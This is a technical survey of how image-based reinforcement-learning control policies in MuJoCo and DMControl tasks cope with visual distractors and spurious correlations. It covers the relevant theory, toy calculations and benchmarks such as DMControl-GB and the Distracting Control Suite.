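# How visual control policies cope with distractors and spurious correlations in MuJoCo benchmarks

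## Control from pixels, distractors and spurious correlations

In continuous control, a branch of reinforcement learning, a program steers a body, usually a robot or a simulated one, by choosing real-valued quantities such as joint torques many times a second. The program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts itself to collect more reward. Much of this research uses the physics simulator MuJoCo, particularly the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of MuJoCo tasks with a common format.

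A control policy can work from exact physical quantities or from camera images alone. Policies that work from images often fail when the background, colours or camera position changes, even though the body, physics and task stay the same. The literature attributes these failures to distractors or spurious correlations, sometimes without distinguishing between them. The two are different problems, and most MuJoCo benchmarks test only distractors.

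### Walker Walk

In Walker Walk, a DMControl task, a two-legged figure that can move only in a vertical plane has to walk forward at 1 metre per second or faster without falling over. The simulator describes the figure's situation, called the state, with 24 numbers, which *Residual Reward Models* (2025) lists as fourteen for body-part orientations, one for torso height and nine for velocities. Every 0.025 seconds the program picks an action, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. An episode lasts 1,000 such steps, or 25 simulated seconds.

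The reward at each step is a product of posture and speed:

reward = posture × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

Speed is the forward velocity in metres per second, clipped to between 0 and 1. Posture is a weighted average of torso height (weight 3/4), which gets the maximum score at 1.2 metres or above, and uprightness (weight 1/4). The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which in DMControl lies between 0 and 1,000. A walker that stands perfectly and never moves earns 1/6 per step, for a return of about 167. One that walks upright at half the target speed earns about 583. One that slides flat along the ground at full speed earns roughly an eighth of the maximum, because the posture term multiplies everything else.

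In the pixel version of the task, the program sees pictures instead of the 24 numbers. A single picture shows where the legs are but not how fast they are moving, so *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a stack of three consecutive colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels, from which a network can infer velocity. This increases the input from 24 numbers to 63,504. The frames may still leave something out, and *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) treats Walker Walk from pixels as partially observed.

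The camera follows the walker, so the walker stays in the middle of the frame and its forward motion shows mainly in its legs and in the ground sliding past. The ground is therefore relevant to the task even though it is part of the background. For this reason, *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), which puts videos behind the DMControl tasks, keeps the floor opaque for the walker but makes it transparent or partly transparent in most tasks.

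### Encoder, policy and critic

A pixel-based controller usually has three learned parts. The encoder turns the stack of frames into a short vector, called the representation. The policy, or actor, turns that vector into an action. The critic uses the vector and an action to estimate how much reward will follow. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), whose design Stone and colleagues also adopted, the encoder has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it outputs a vector of 50 numbers.

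Many of the experiments train these parts with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, set out in full. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it stores past experience in a buffer and goes on learning from it after the policy has changed. From the buffer it draws records of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation, and it trains the critic Q to satisfy

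Q(now, action) ≈ reward + γ × [Q(next, next action) − α × log π(next action)]

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and π is the probability density that the policy assigns to the next action. The last term adds a bonus for randomness, scaled by α. The policy then shifts towards actions with high critic values, while the bonus keeps it from settling on one action too early.

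In DrQ, the method of *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, only the critic's error updates the convolutional layers; the policy's gradients don't reach them. The encoder therefore learns to keep whatever helps predict future reward, whether it causes the reward or only correlates with it.

Learning from images is hard even when the scene contains nothing irrelevant. Yarats and colleagues trained SAC for 1,000 episodes on Walker Walk. It reached a return of 974 from the state but only 33 from pixels, and the pixel return is well below what standing still would earn. In the later set-up of Stone and colleagues, plain SAC scored 228 from pixels, and two variants that randomly crop the training images scored 762 and 711, with standard errors above 170. These results are old and better methods followed quickly, but they still matter for interpreting a fall in score, because a method that scores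 228 on the clean scene can't drop by many points when the background changes.

### What changes, and what it predicts

An appearance shift is a change in how the scene looks between training and test, while the physics and reward stay the same. A distractor is something in the image that varies but does not affect which action is best, such as a video playing behind the walker. In a spurious correlation, an irrelevant feature is associated with the right action or the reward in the training data, but that association may not hold at test time.

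Some papers use "spurious" more loosely than this. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) uses "spurious variation" for features that vary across episodes and have no bearing on optimal actions, which are plain distractors. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reserves "spurious correlation" for two variables that do not cause each other but share a hidden common cause. In its example, a self-driving car meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. The pattern comes from human activity, not brightness, and a special event can put heavy traffic on a dark road. When Ding and colleagues built this correlation into a driving simulator and then changed it, SAC's normalised score fell from 1.00 to 0.56. (Its input was a short list of state variables, not images.) They also count correlations between two features that both matter, such as the positions of a door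 and its handle. These are a different problem, because a policy cannot solve it by ignoring either feature.

For a background in a control task, three cases need separate treatment.

- **Constant:** the background looks the same in every training frame.
- **Independent:** the background changes during training, but its changes have nothing to do with the task.
- **Predictive:** the background changes, and in training its changes go along with the right action or with reward.

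*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026), a study of rule learning outside robotics, distinguishes the last two in the same way. Its spurious cues agree with the correct label at a set rate in training and only about half the time at test, while its "nuisance" inputs are independent of the label throughout. The paper also notes that independent inputs can still correlate with the label by chance in a finite sample. With n independent examples and d irrelevant input values of standard deviation σ, the vector of chance correlations with a ±1 label has an average squared length of σ²d/n. For images, d is large, and n may be much smaller than the number of frames, because a thousand frames from one video are far from a thousand independent backgrounds. A policy trained against a handful of videos can therefore learn accidental correlations.

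*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of a distractor that predicts progress. The study trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earns reward. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which advance as the character does. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, which only removes information, modestly raised average reward on unseen levels, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Song and colleagues distinguish their work from benchmarks with changing backgrounds because their setting requires the background to correlate with progress.

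Correlated distractors can also do harm when the correlations still hold at test time. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) added irrelevant coordinates to the state version of Walker Walk and other tasks. Some of these imitate the statistics of real body measurements, and others drift with progress through the episode. In the hardest Walker Walk setting, SAC reached a return of 414 with all coordinates and 785 with only the real ones. Keeping the coordinates most informative about the agent's actions lowered the return to 87. Liu and colleagues instead randomise the actions and keep the coordinates whose behaviour changes as a result, which raised the return to 842. Since the agents met the same kind of distractors in training and at test, the return of 414 reflects how hard learning was, not a shortcut that later failed.

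### A robot that must go left or right

A small calculation shows how a predictive background affects a learner. Suppose a robot has to go left or right to reach a target, which is equally often on either side. Its encoder reads the target's position correctly 90% of the time. The wall has one of two colours, each paired with a side, and in training the colour indicates the correct side 95% of the time. The encoder's errors are independent of the colour's.

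The cues agree and are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of trials, agree and are wrong in 0.5%, and disagree in the remaining 14%. Colour alone is right in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of trials and position alone in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, so colour is right in about two thirds of the disagreements. The best way to use both cues is therefore to follow colour whenever they disagree, which is the same as always following colour.

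| How often colour matches the correct side at test | Best policy from training | Position-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% (colour is random) | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (link reversed) | 5% | 90% |

The learned policy is the best one for its training data, on which the position-only policy scores five points lower. A million more episodes with the same 95% link would not change which policy is best, but data with a weaker link or a better encoder could. If the encoder read the position correctly 96% of the time, its reading would be right in most cases where position and wall disagreed, and the best policy would ignore the wall. A network is therefore more likely to learn a shortcut when it reads the relevant feature poorly, as it may early in training.

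If the wall is instead grey in every training episode, its colour carries no information about whether the target is left or right. The policy has no shortcut to learn from the colour, and the best available policy uses position and scores 90%. The robot may still fail if somebody paints the wall blue.

A single artificial neuron illustrates the reason. Suppose it computes w·x + v·b + c, where x is the part of the image with the target, b is the wall, w and v are weights and c is a constant. While the wall stays at one value b₀, training can determine only the sum v·b₀ + c. Gradient descent moves v along the direction of b₀ and leaves the components of v orthogonal to b₀ at their random starting values. A new wall b₁ then shifts the output by v·(b₁ − b₀), which no training example constrained. Real encoders are deeper and nonlinear, but their training also gives them no constraint to produce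 sensible outputs for pixels absent from the training data.

Both failures lower the score under a new background, but through different mechanisms. In this toy case, the blue wall pushes the neuron's output the same way whichever side the target is on, so at worst the robot always turns in one direction and scores 50%. The robot that learned the colour rule can drop to 5% because it follows the colour, which now indicates the wrong direction.

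If the wall colour varies randomly during training, a policy that follows it earns less reward, so training discourages the policy from relying on it. The policy must still learn the task while much of the image changes in ways irrelevant to it, and a small set of backgrounds may contain chance correlations that mislead the policy.

The example also shows a limit of Liu and colleagues' approach. The robot cannot move the target, but it needs to see the target to know where to go. In Walker Walk, much of what the agent needs to see is also what it controls, but this does not hold for every task.

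### Clean training and distracted training

In one of the two most common protocols, clean training, the policy is trained on the original DMControl scene and distractors appear only at test. This tests whether a policy trained on one appearance still works under another, such as when a grey wall is painted blue. A fall in score at first sight suggests that the input was unfamiliar. Stone and colleagues point out that the original scene also gives the policy no practice in ignoring irrelevant changes, because the camera set-up, lighting and background are fixed and every change in the image reflects a change in the task state.

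In distracted training, the distractors are present from the start. Testing with the same distractors measures whether an algorithm can learn the task despite irrelevant changes. Testing with held-out backgrounds also measures whether the policy has learned to ignore backgrounds in general or only those it saw in training. Doing well on the first test doesn't guarantee doing well on the second. Zhu and colleagues report that RePo learns well among moving distractors but that its encoder is still vulnerable to very different scenes, and they add a separate step to adapt it at test time.

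Stone and colleagues ran both protocols as separate experiments, and scores on one are of little use for predicting scores on the other. Image augmentation makes the protocols somewhat harder to distinguish, because a researcher who blends photographs into the training images also shows the encoder varied scenes. Augmentation still differs from distractors in that the researcher chooses it and can produce as much as needed. Stone and colleagues treat distractors as part of the problem, which the agent can neither switch off nor add to.

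Neither protocol, as researchers usually run it, links the distractor to the right action. A test for a learned shortcut must link the two during training and then break the link, as in the wall-colour example. In recorded robot data, the link can arise unintentionally. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) names camera viewpoint, background and lighting as features that may correlate with successful actions in the training set.

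## What theory says about ignoring irrelevant features

An encoder that kept only the walker's pose and velocity would cope with both distractors and spurious correlations, since neither a new video nor a misleading wall colour would reach the policy. Theoretical results establish when such an encoder exists, which training objectives favour it, and how much return a policy can lose when its encoder falls short. These guarantees rest on assumptions that some ordinary distractors violate.

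### Task state and noise

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a block MDP, a hidden state z generates the image x, and two different hidden states never generate the same image. A perfect decoder can therefore recover the hidden state from any image, but the program has to learn that decoder.

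Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, split the hidden state into a task state s and a noise state ξ, so that z = (s, ξ). In their example, an agent with a camera walks along a path beside a pond. Its position on the path is s, while ξ covers the ducks, the ripples and the light. In this model, the exogenous block MDP, the two parts start independently of each other and then evolve separately:

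p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(ξ′ | ξ)

Efroni and colleagues state in words that the noise should not affect the task. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) write this requirement into the definition by making the reward a function R(s, a) of only the task state s and action a. The ideal encoder maps each image to its s and discards the noise ξ. For a walker in front of a looping video, ξ is the frame number, which increases by one at each step until the video restarts.

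A learner that ignores ξ needs much less experience. With S task states and a video of 1,000 frames, a learner that treats every combination of state and frame as a new situation faces 1,000 × S situations instead of S. Efroni and colleagues show that an earlier algorithm with guarantees for ordinary block MDPs does this. It learns by telling real transitions from fake ones, and because the ducks in the video are useful for that, it keeps track of them along with the task state.

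The formula restricts how the noise moves, not how the picture looks. The image may mix s and ξ in any way that leaves both recoverable, so a repainted body or a camera that drifts on its own counts as noise. Other distractors don't fit:

- **Occlusion.** If a passing object hides the walker's leg, two leg positions can produce the same image, and no perfect decoder exists. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, point out that the same image can then have two different correct values, which makes the critic's learning problem ill-posed.
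- **Camera motion.** A camera that swings far enough to cut off part of the body has the same effect as occlusion. If the robot carries the camera, its actions move the viewpoint, and the camera's pose belongs to s even when the reward does not depend on it.
- **Backgrounds that react.** Shadows follow the robot, and ducks may fly off when someone approaches. The next noise state then depends on s. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in a relaxed model, as long as the noise has no effect on expected reward.

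A planted correlation does not fit the exogenous block MDP either, because that model requires the task-relevant state and the irrelevant features to start out independent. In the earlier example of the robot that must go left or right, wall colour and target side are correlated from the first frame. The model's theorems therefore apply to distractors but not to planted correlations.

### When two images count as the same

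The ideal encoder is defined by a split between relevant and irrelevant features, which the program is not given. Bisimulation instead groups states by their consequences. Two states are bisimilar if, under every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot. The positions of the dishes and the dirt on them matter, but new wallpaper changes neither the rewards nor what happens next, so kitchens that differ only in wallpaper are bisimilar.

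A bisimulation relation gives only a yes or no. A bisimulation metric measures how far apart two images are in their consequences:

d(x₁, x₂) = max over actions a of [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ × W(x₁, x₂, a) ]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of possible next images, which is the smallest average distance d over all ways of pairing outcomes from x₁ with outcomes from x₂. Because W depends on d, the formula defines d in terms of itself, but applying it repeatedly from any starting guess converges on a single answer.

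Luo and colleagues prove that this metric puts two images of the same task state at distance zero, whatever their backgrounds:

1. Start from the guess that every distance is zero. Two images x and x₊ with the same s are then at distance zero.
2. Suppose this still holds after n applications of the formula. The reward depends only on s and the action, so the reward term for x and x₊ is zero.
3. Both images lead to the same distribution over next task states, p(s′ | s, a). Pair the outcomes so that both members of each pair have the same s′, and let their backgrounds differ freely.
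4. By the supposition, each of these pairs is at distance zero, so W is zero too. The distance between x and x₊ therefore stays at zero after application n + 1, and also in the limit.

The proof that exact bisimulation ignores noise requires that the reward and the next task state not depend on the noise, but it would still hold if the noise depended on the task state. Exact bisimulation can therefore ignore ducks that fly away from the walker. The metric can also merge task states whose differences don't affect the reward or later motion, such as how far the walker has already travelled on a uniform, endless floor.

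Bisimulation can merge too many states early in training. Efroni and colleagues note that all states look bisimilar if the agent has received the same reward everywhere. In a task that rewards only success, the learned representation then does not help the agent find its first success.

The maximum over actions is also hard to compute when actions are continuous, and it includes differences under actions that no sensible policy would take. Practical algorithms therefore use a policy-dependent metric or a related one. The policy-dependent metric replaces the maximum with the average reward and the average next-image distribution under the current policy. The zero-distance proof still works if the policy ignores the noise, but an optimal policy need not ignore it.

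Luo and colleagues construct a counterexample from two equally good actions. To illustrate with γ = 0.9, suppose one action earns 0.9 now and nothing later, while the other earns nothing now and 1 at the next step, so both are worth 0.9. A policy that takes the first action in front of a grey wall and the second in front of a blue wall is optimal. But the immediate rewards differ by 0.9, so the policy-dependent metric puts the two images at least 0.9 apart even though the task state is the same. An encoder trained to match this metric would learn to encode the wall colour. Ties like this may be rare, but the same problem arises whenever a partly trained policy reacts to the background, because the metric then counts the policy's mistake as a real difference between the images.

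The gap between theory and algorithm is even wider in practice. Luo and colleagues note that the algorithms estimate the metric from experience that earlier policies collected, and use learned transition models that have their own errors.

### Keeping enough and dropping the rest

A representation is sufficient if it keeps what the task needs, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Many guarantees in this literature concern only sufficiency. Whenever the block assumption holds, the full image is sufficient, and any encoder that preserves all the information in the image, including any distractors, is sufficient too.

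Bisimulation relations have the same loophole. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) work with histories of past images and actions, and observe that a relation that treats every history as different is trivially a bisimulation relation. Only the coarsest bisimulation relation drops everything irrelevant. Their training objective penalises an encoder if adding the history to the current representation improves predictions of the reward or the next representation. They prove that the best encoders under this objective induce bisimulation relations, provided that exact sufficiency is attainable. An encoder that preserves the entire history also achieves exact sufficiency, and Freed and colleagues state that their theorems do not imply that distractors disappear.

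A bottleneck pushes the encoder to discard irrelevant features. The encoder outputs a unit-length vector and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which limits how much information can get through. The noise also makes exact sufficiency impossible, so the method can only approach the ideal described by the bisimulation theorem. Experiments must show whether the encoder actually discards the distractors.

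*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a common family of training objectives, based on mutual information, produces representations sufficient for control. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper calls a representation π\*-sufficient if states that share a representation also share an optimal policy, and Q\*-sufficient if those states share the optimal value of every action. The second condition is stricter. It guarantees that Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from experience, can find the optimal policy, while the first guarantees only that the representation can express it.

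| Objective | Mutual information that it maximises | Always sufficient? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Between the next representation and the current representation plus action | Yes, for every reward function | Keeps all predictable distractors |
| State-only | Between the current representation and a later one | No | Can lose features that the next action sets afresh |
| Inverse | Between the action and a later representation, given the current one | No | Can lose features that actions do not influence |

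The forward objective is sufficient because a representation that predicts everything predictable also predicts future reward. For the same reason, the representation is far from minimal. It can drop noise that is sampled independently at each step, but encoding a distractor video raises the objective because the video's current frames help predict its next ones.

For the other two objectives, Rakelly and colleagues built small MDPs in which a representation maximises the objective but merges states that require different actions. Planning with that representation achieved half the optimal return in both cases. These results assume data from every state and perfect optimisation, so the failures come from the objectives themselves.

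### Goals that the robot cannot move

The inverse objective is attractive for ignoring distractors because a video behind the robot does not help predict the action the robot just took. But the objective can also lead an encoder to discard the goal. Suppose a robot hand has to reach a target and each action moves the hand by a known amount. The hand's positions before and after a step reveal the action exactly, so an encoder can maximize the objective without representing the target's position. A policy that relies on this encoder cannot tell where to go. An encoder that keeps the target scores equally well, so the objective does not favor keeping it when capacity is limited.

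Also requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't generally solve this. If the robot earns a reward only when its hand touches the target, the reward is zero for every target position where they aren't in contact. The proof by Rakelly and colleagues similarly uses two states that have equal immediate rewards but need different actions.

They also tested this in a simple video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and then trained SAC on the representations. With the inverse objective, SAC learned more slowly and ended at a lower return, and a decoder could not recover the fruit's position accurately. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open. The state-only representation predicted whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance, because a single action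 could open or close it at the next step. The forward objective worked in both versions. The differences grew when ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step, filled the background. The circles are an easy case for the forward objective because they are unpredictable, and a natural video would be harder.

In an exogenous block MDP, the transition formula alone would allow a fixed target to count as noise, since no action moves it. The target belongs in the endogenous state s because it affects the reward, which can depend only on s.

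One-step inverse prediction can also lose features the agent controls. For example, a robot might step left or right along a row of numbered squares, with an encoder that keeps only the remainder after dividing the square's number by three. Two successive remainders are always enough to determine the direction of the step, but the encoder cannot distinguish square 2 from square 5.

Efroni and colleagues filter out distractors by predicting whole sequences of actions. Their algorithm tries many action sequences from the start of an episode and trains a classifier to guess, from the final image, which sequence produced it. If the classifier cannot tell two sequences apart, they have reached the same task state, and the algorithm drops one. Distractors don't help the classifier, because they behave the same way whatever the agent does. With S task states, A actions and H steps per episode, the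 number of samples needed grows with (S × A)² × H and does not depend on the number of noise states. The proof requires a finite set of task states and nearly deterministic motion, so it does not cover a MuJoCo robot. The algorithm would also ignore a target that appears in a random place in each episode, since no sequence of actions affects where it is.

### How much return a policy can lose

An encoder that does not fully ignore distractors may still be good enough. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much performance a policy trained on clean images can lose when distractors are added. They represent the distractors as a function f that turns each clean image x into a distracted version f(x), for example by replacing the background. The central quantity in the bound is ϱ, the largest distance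 between the encoder's outputs for x and f(x).

The main assumptions are about smoothness. A function is Lipschitz if a change in its input alters its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The bound assumes this for the encoder, policy, reward and physics. With unchanged physics, the argument is short. The distractor shifts the representation by at most ϱ, so it shifts the action by at most L_π × ϱ and the reward at that step by at most L_r × L_π × ϱ, where L_π and L_r are the multiples for the policy and for the reward's dependence on the action. Adding up the discounted steps 0 to T gives

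gap in discounted return ≤ L_r × L_π × ϱ × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the final fraction is about 100. Small differences in physics or starting position add two more terms. In the full result, training on a limited number of episodes, n, also adds terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

The short argument compares the clean and distracted actions at the same sequence of states, but in a real test a wrong action also changes the next state. For example, if the walker leans a little too far, the policy then has to act from a posture it would not otherwise have reached. If the derivation lets the states diverge, the bound still goes to zero with ϱ, but it gains a factor that can grow exponentially with time. If small differences grow by 10% per step, a hundred steps multiply them by almost 14,000. A small ϱ therefore still helps, but the published formula can badly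 understate how much damage a given ϱ may do.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that ϱ is the only factor in the bound that a designer can control, but training also shapes L_π, the policy's sensitivity, and they later suggest reducing it. Rescaling can lower ϱ and raise L_π without changing behaviour. For example, dividing the representation by ten and multiplying the policy's input weights by ten makes ϱ ten times smaller. A small ϱ must also be accompanied by good training performance, because an encoder that gives the same output for every image has ϱ = 0 but is useless.

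Lyu and colleagues ran their own tests on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB), which trains policies on clean DMControl scenes and tests them with random colours or video backgrounds. They trained six methods for 500,000 steps, recorded trajectories in the clean scene, and changed only the colours or backgrounds in the recorded images. These changes generally shifted DrQ's representations and actions the most on Walker Walk and a task where a finger spins an object. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which are known to generalise well, had small shifts on most tasks. SODA and SVEA train with heavily altered images, while PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on photographs. CURL and PAD, which add other self-supervised objectives, mostly fell in between.

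This ordering agrees with the theory, and the action shifts avoid the scaling problem. But the evidence is still a correlation across six methods that differ in many other ways, and the fixed trajectories don't show how errors compound. The check of the smoothness assumption is weaker. Lyu and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of images and found the largest ratio of action change to representation change, but any finite sample of distinct representations has a largest ratio. They acknowledge that the physics may not always be smooth, and a foot striking the floor is close to the kind of sudden change the assumption excludes.

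The bound gives a condition that a good encoder must meet, but not a method for training one. In clean training the encoder never receives f(x), so nothing in the data keeps ϱ small.

### Learning from several environments

Training in more than one environment provides some of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues consider a family of environments that share their task states, physics and rewards but produce different images. They build on invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the features whose relationship to a target quantity stays the same across environments. This helps separate causal relationships, which should hold when the wallpaper or lighting changes, from accidental ones, which may not.

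Suppose the wall-colour robot is trained in two environments. Wall colour indicates the correct side 99% of the time in one and 91% in the other, while the encoder's reading of the target position is right 90% of the time in both. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each gives the original 95% link, so the best policy still follows wall colour. A learner restricted to stable relationships would use position instead, despite its lower training score, because only the colour's reliability changes between environments. If colour were right 95% of the time in both, comparing the environments would give no basis for rejecting it.

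For control, a representation must keep more than the direct causes of reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to keep all the reward's causal ancestors, meaning the variables that influence the reward now or through later steps. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, position and angle determine the current reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. The theorem relies on three assumptions:

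- each image reveals its task state;
- given the current observation, the components of the next one vary independently of each other;
- each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

The theorem shows that this set of variables is sufficient, but finding it from data requires further conditions. The environments must differ in ways that expose the irrelevant variables, so a single environment may not be enough. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the standard requirement that no intervention acts directly on the quantity to be predicted. Test images must also have something in common with training images, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the problem becomes arbitrarily hard if every environment has an entirely separate set of images.

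"Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs" gives an exact algorithm for linear relationships among variables that have already been identified, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, the paper uses an approximation without the same guarantee. A classifier is trained to identify each image's environment from its representation, while the encoder is trained to prevent this and still predict rewards and next images. This could make the encoder discard useful information about the robot's pose if some poses are more common in certain environments, because the pose would then help identify the environment.

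Zhang and colleagues ran small tests. On Cheetah Run, a DMControl task in which a two-legged body runs, they trained a predictive model on two background colours and tested it on two others. Its error was lower than that of the same method trained on one colour or a model trained on the pooled data. In a cart-and-pole task with state inputs, they added misleading copies of the true state, multiplied by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 at test, and added noise to the true values to encourage reliance on the copies. The invariant method had a much smaller gap between training and test than SAC trained on pooled data.

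Tomar and colleagues apply the same idea within a single task by treating each successive policy as a new environment, since each one changes the distribution of actions. When the inputs are state variables, this can help a model learn which variables influence which others. It does little to prepare a model trained on clean images for an unfamiliar background, because actions don't change the background, so it looks the same under every policy during training.

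## How the distractor benchmarks are built

Measuring how well a policy ignores irrelevant features requires scenes that look different but have the same physics and reward. Some benchmarks render the ordinary image and then replace its background pixels with a photograph or video frame. Others change the simulated scene before rendering, for example by putting a new texture on the sky or moving the camera. Replacing pixels is simpler, but it can't change the lighting or the viewpoint.

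None of the benchmarks below is designed so that a distractor predicts the right action, although one of them revealed an accidental correlation in the original DMControl scenes.

### Video in place of the floor

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) objected that the standard simulators were far simpler than the real world. MuJoCo's core physics code takes up about one megabyte, while a robot's stereo camera produces over ten megabytes per second. They proposed adding natural images to simulated tasks, because such images are varied, quick to collect and easy to divide into training and test sets.

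Their MuJoCo version, PixelMuJoCo, has four tasks: Ant, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. These come from OpenAI Gym, not DMControl, so their returns are not on DMControl's scale of 0 to 1,000. A camera follows the body, and driving videos from Kinetics, a dataset of human actions, replace the black floor. The background shows consecutive frames of a randomly chosen video, so its motion is natural. The policy's input is a stack of four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels and converted to grayscale.

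PixelMuJoCo uses the same 840 videos for training and testing, so it doesn't test policies on new footage, even though the paper stresses separating training and test data fairly. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their recommended benchmarks because some algorithms learned equally good policies when pure noise replaced the image.

The 2020 paper on Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder to match a bisimulation metric, used DMControl tasks with grayscale videos behind the robots. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) describes the usual technique in such experiments. After the simulator renders a frame, a program finds the floor and background by their colour and replaces those pixels with a natural image or video.

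A grayscale video is an easier distractor than a colour one if the robot keeps its colour. Grey pixels have equal red, green and blue values, while the walker is orange, so subtracting blue from red gives zero everywhere in the video and a positive value on the body. An encoder's first layer can represent this filter, which would remove any grayscale video, including one not seen in training. The filter would not remove a colour video or help in PixelMuJoCo, where the robot is also grey.

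### DMC Remastered

Grigsby and Qi built their own benchmark, DMC Remastered, by changing the simulated scene. A number called the visual seed determines its appearance:

- **Floor:** one of more than 300 textures, including rock, grass, sand, ice and concrete.
- **Background:** one of more than 100 landscape photographs.
- **Colour:** any colour for the robot's body, and a second random colour for a target if there is one.
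- **Camera and light:** small changes in the camera's position and angle, and changes in the position and quality of the light.

The benchmark covers 24 tasks in 10 DMControl domains, where a domain is a body and its surroundings. Some changes don't apply to every domain. In Reacher, for example, where an arm moves its tip to a target, the default camera looks straight down and shows no background. A visual seed sets the scene's appearance, and seed 0 gives the original DMControl scene. A separate "dynamics seed" sets the robot's starting position, so a researcher can show the same motion in many styles.

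In the main protocol, the policy trains only on visual seed 0. Grigsby and Qi then test it on 100 other visual seeds with three starting positions each, or 300 episodes in all. They can also switch on one kind of change at a time to see whether the floor, the camera or something else causes a failure. A second mode draws a new visual seed after every episode and keeps separate ranges of seeds for training and testing. In early trials, eight seeds running in parallel gave too little variety to help except in the simplest domains, and the authors concentrated on clean training because of the cost.

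They report the drop as a fraction of the training return:

generalisation error = (training return − test return) / training return

Dividing the drop in return by the clean return allows comparisons between methods with different clean scores, but an error of 100% does not mean the same thing in every task. If a walker's return falls from 900 to the 167 it gets for standing still, the error is 81%, even though it no longer walks.

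Grigsby and Qi chose the camera and lighting ranges by generating many scenes and checking that they did not hide important information. This helps separate failures caused by unfamiliar appearance from failures caused by missing information. They attribute any remaining error to overfitting to irrelevant visual features, which they describe as dependence on features that correlate spuriously with high reward. The benchmark can't establish this, because a policy can also fail on a new background when training never constrained its response to that background, as the earlier single-neuron example showed.

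### DMControl-GB

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced DMControl-GB. Its five tasks are Walker Walk, Walker Stand, Cartpole Swingup, Ball in Cup Catch and Finger Spin. A policy trains for 500,000 steps in the original scene, with a stack of three colour frames as input. It then faces four tests:

| Test | What changes | What stays |
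|---|---|---|
| color_easy | Colours of the background, floor and robot | Camera and shapes |
| color_hard | The same colours, over a wider range | Camera and shapes |
| video_easy | A natural video replaces the skybox, the distant surface around the scene | Floor, robot and camera |
| video_hard | A natural video replaces the whole background, including the floor | Robot and camera |

The paper's main results come from color_hard and video_easy, and the results for the other two tests are in an appendix. Hansen and Wang do not state how many videos the tests use.

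Removing the ground plane in video_hard increases the number of distracting pixels and also removes the robot's shadow. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline methods tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward but need not be present at test. This is the accidental correlation mentioned above. It is present in every training episode in the original scene because the shadow moves with the body.

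In Walker Walk, video_hard changes more than the scene's appearance. It also removes the moving ground, which is a cue to the walker's speed, and the ground line, which shows how far a foot is from landing. The policy can still infer much of this information from the legs.

Missing ground cues can't fully explain the low scores. In Cartpole Swingup, the cart runs on a rail and the floor doesn't matter, yet the return of SODA, the method proposed in the same paper, still fell from 758 on video_easy to 429 on video_hard.

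### The Distracting Control Suite

The Distracting Control Suite of Stone and colleagues can vary the camera, colours and background together. It uses six tasks: Ball in Cup Catch, Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Finger Spin, Reacher Easy and Walker Walk. The suite changes the scene before rendering and does not alter the physics.

Each type of distractor has a static and a dynamic mode. In static mode, the program picks a camera pose, a set of colours and a background image at the start of each episode and keeps them until it ends. In dynamic mode, all of these change smoothly during the episode, so the policy sees a slightly different appearance in nearly every frame.

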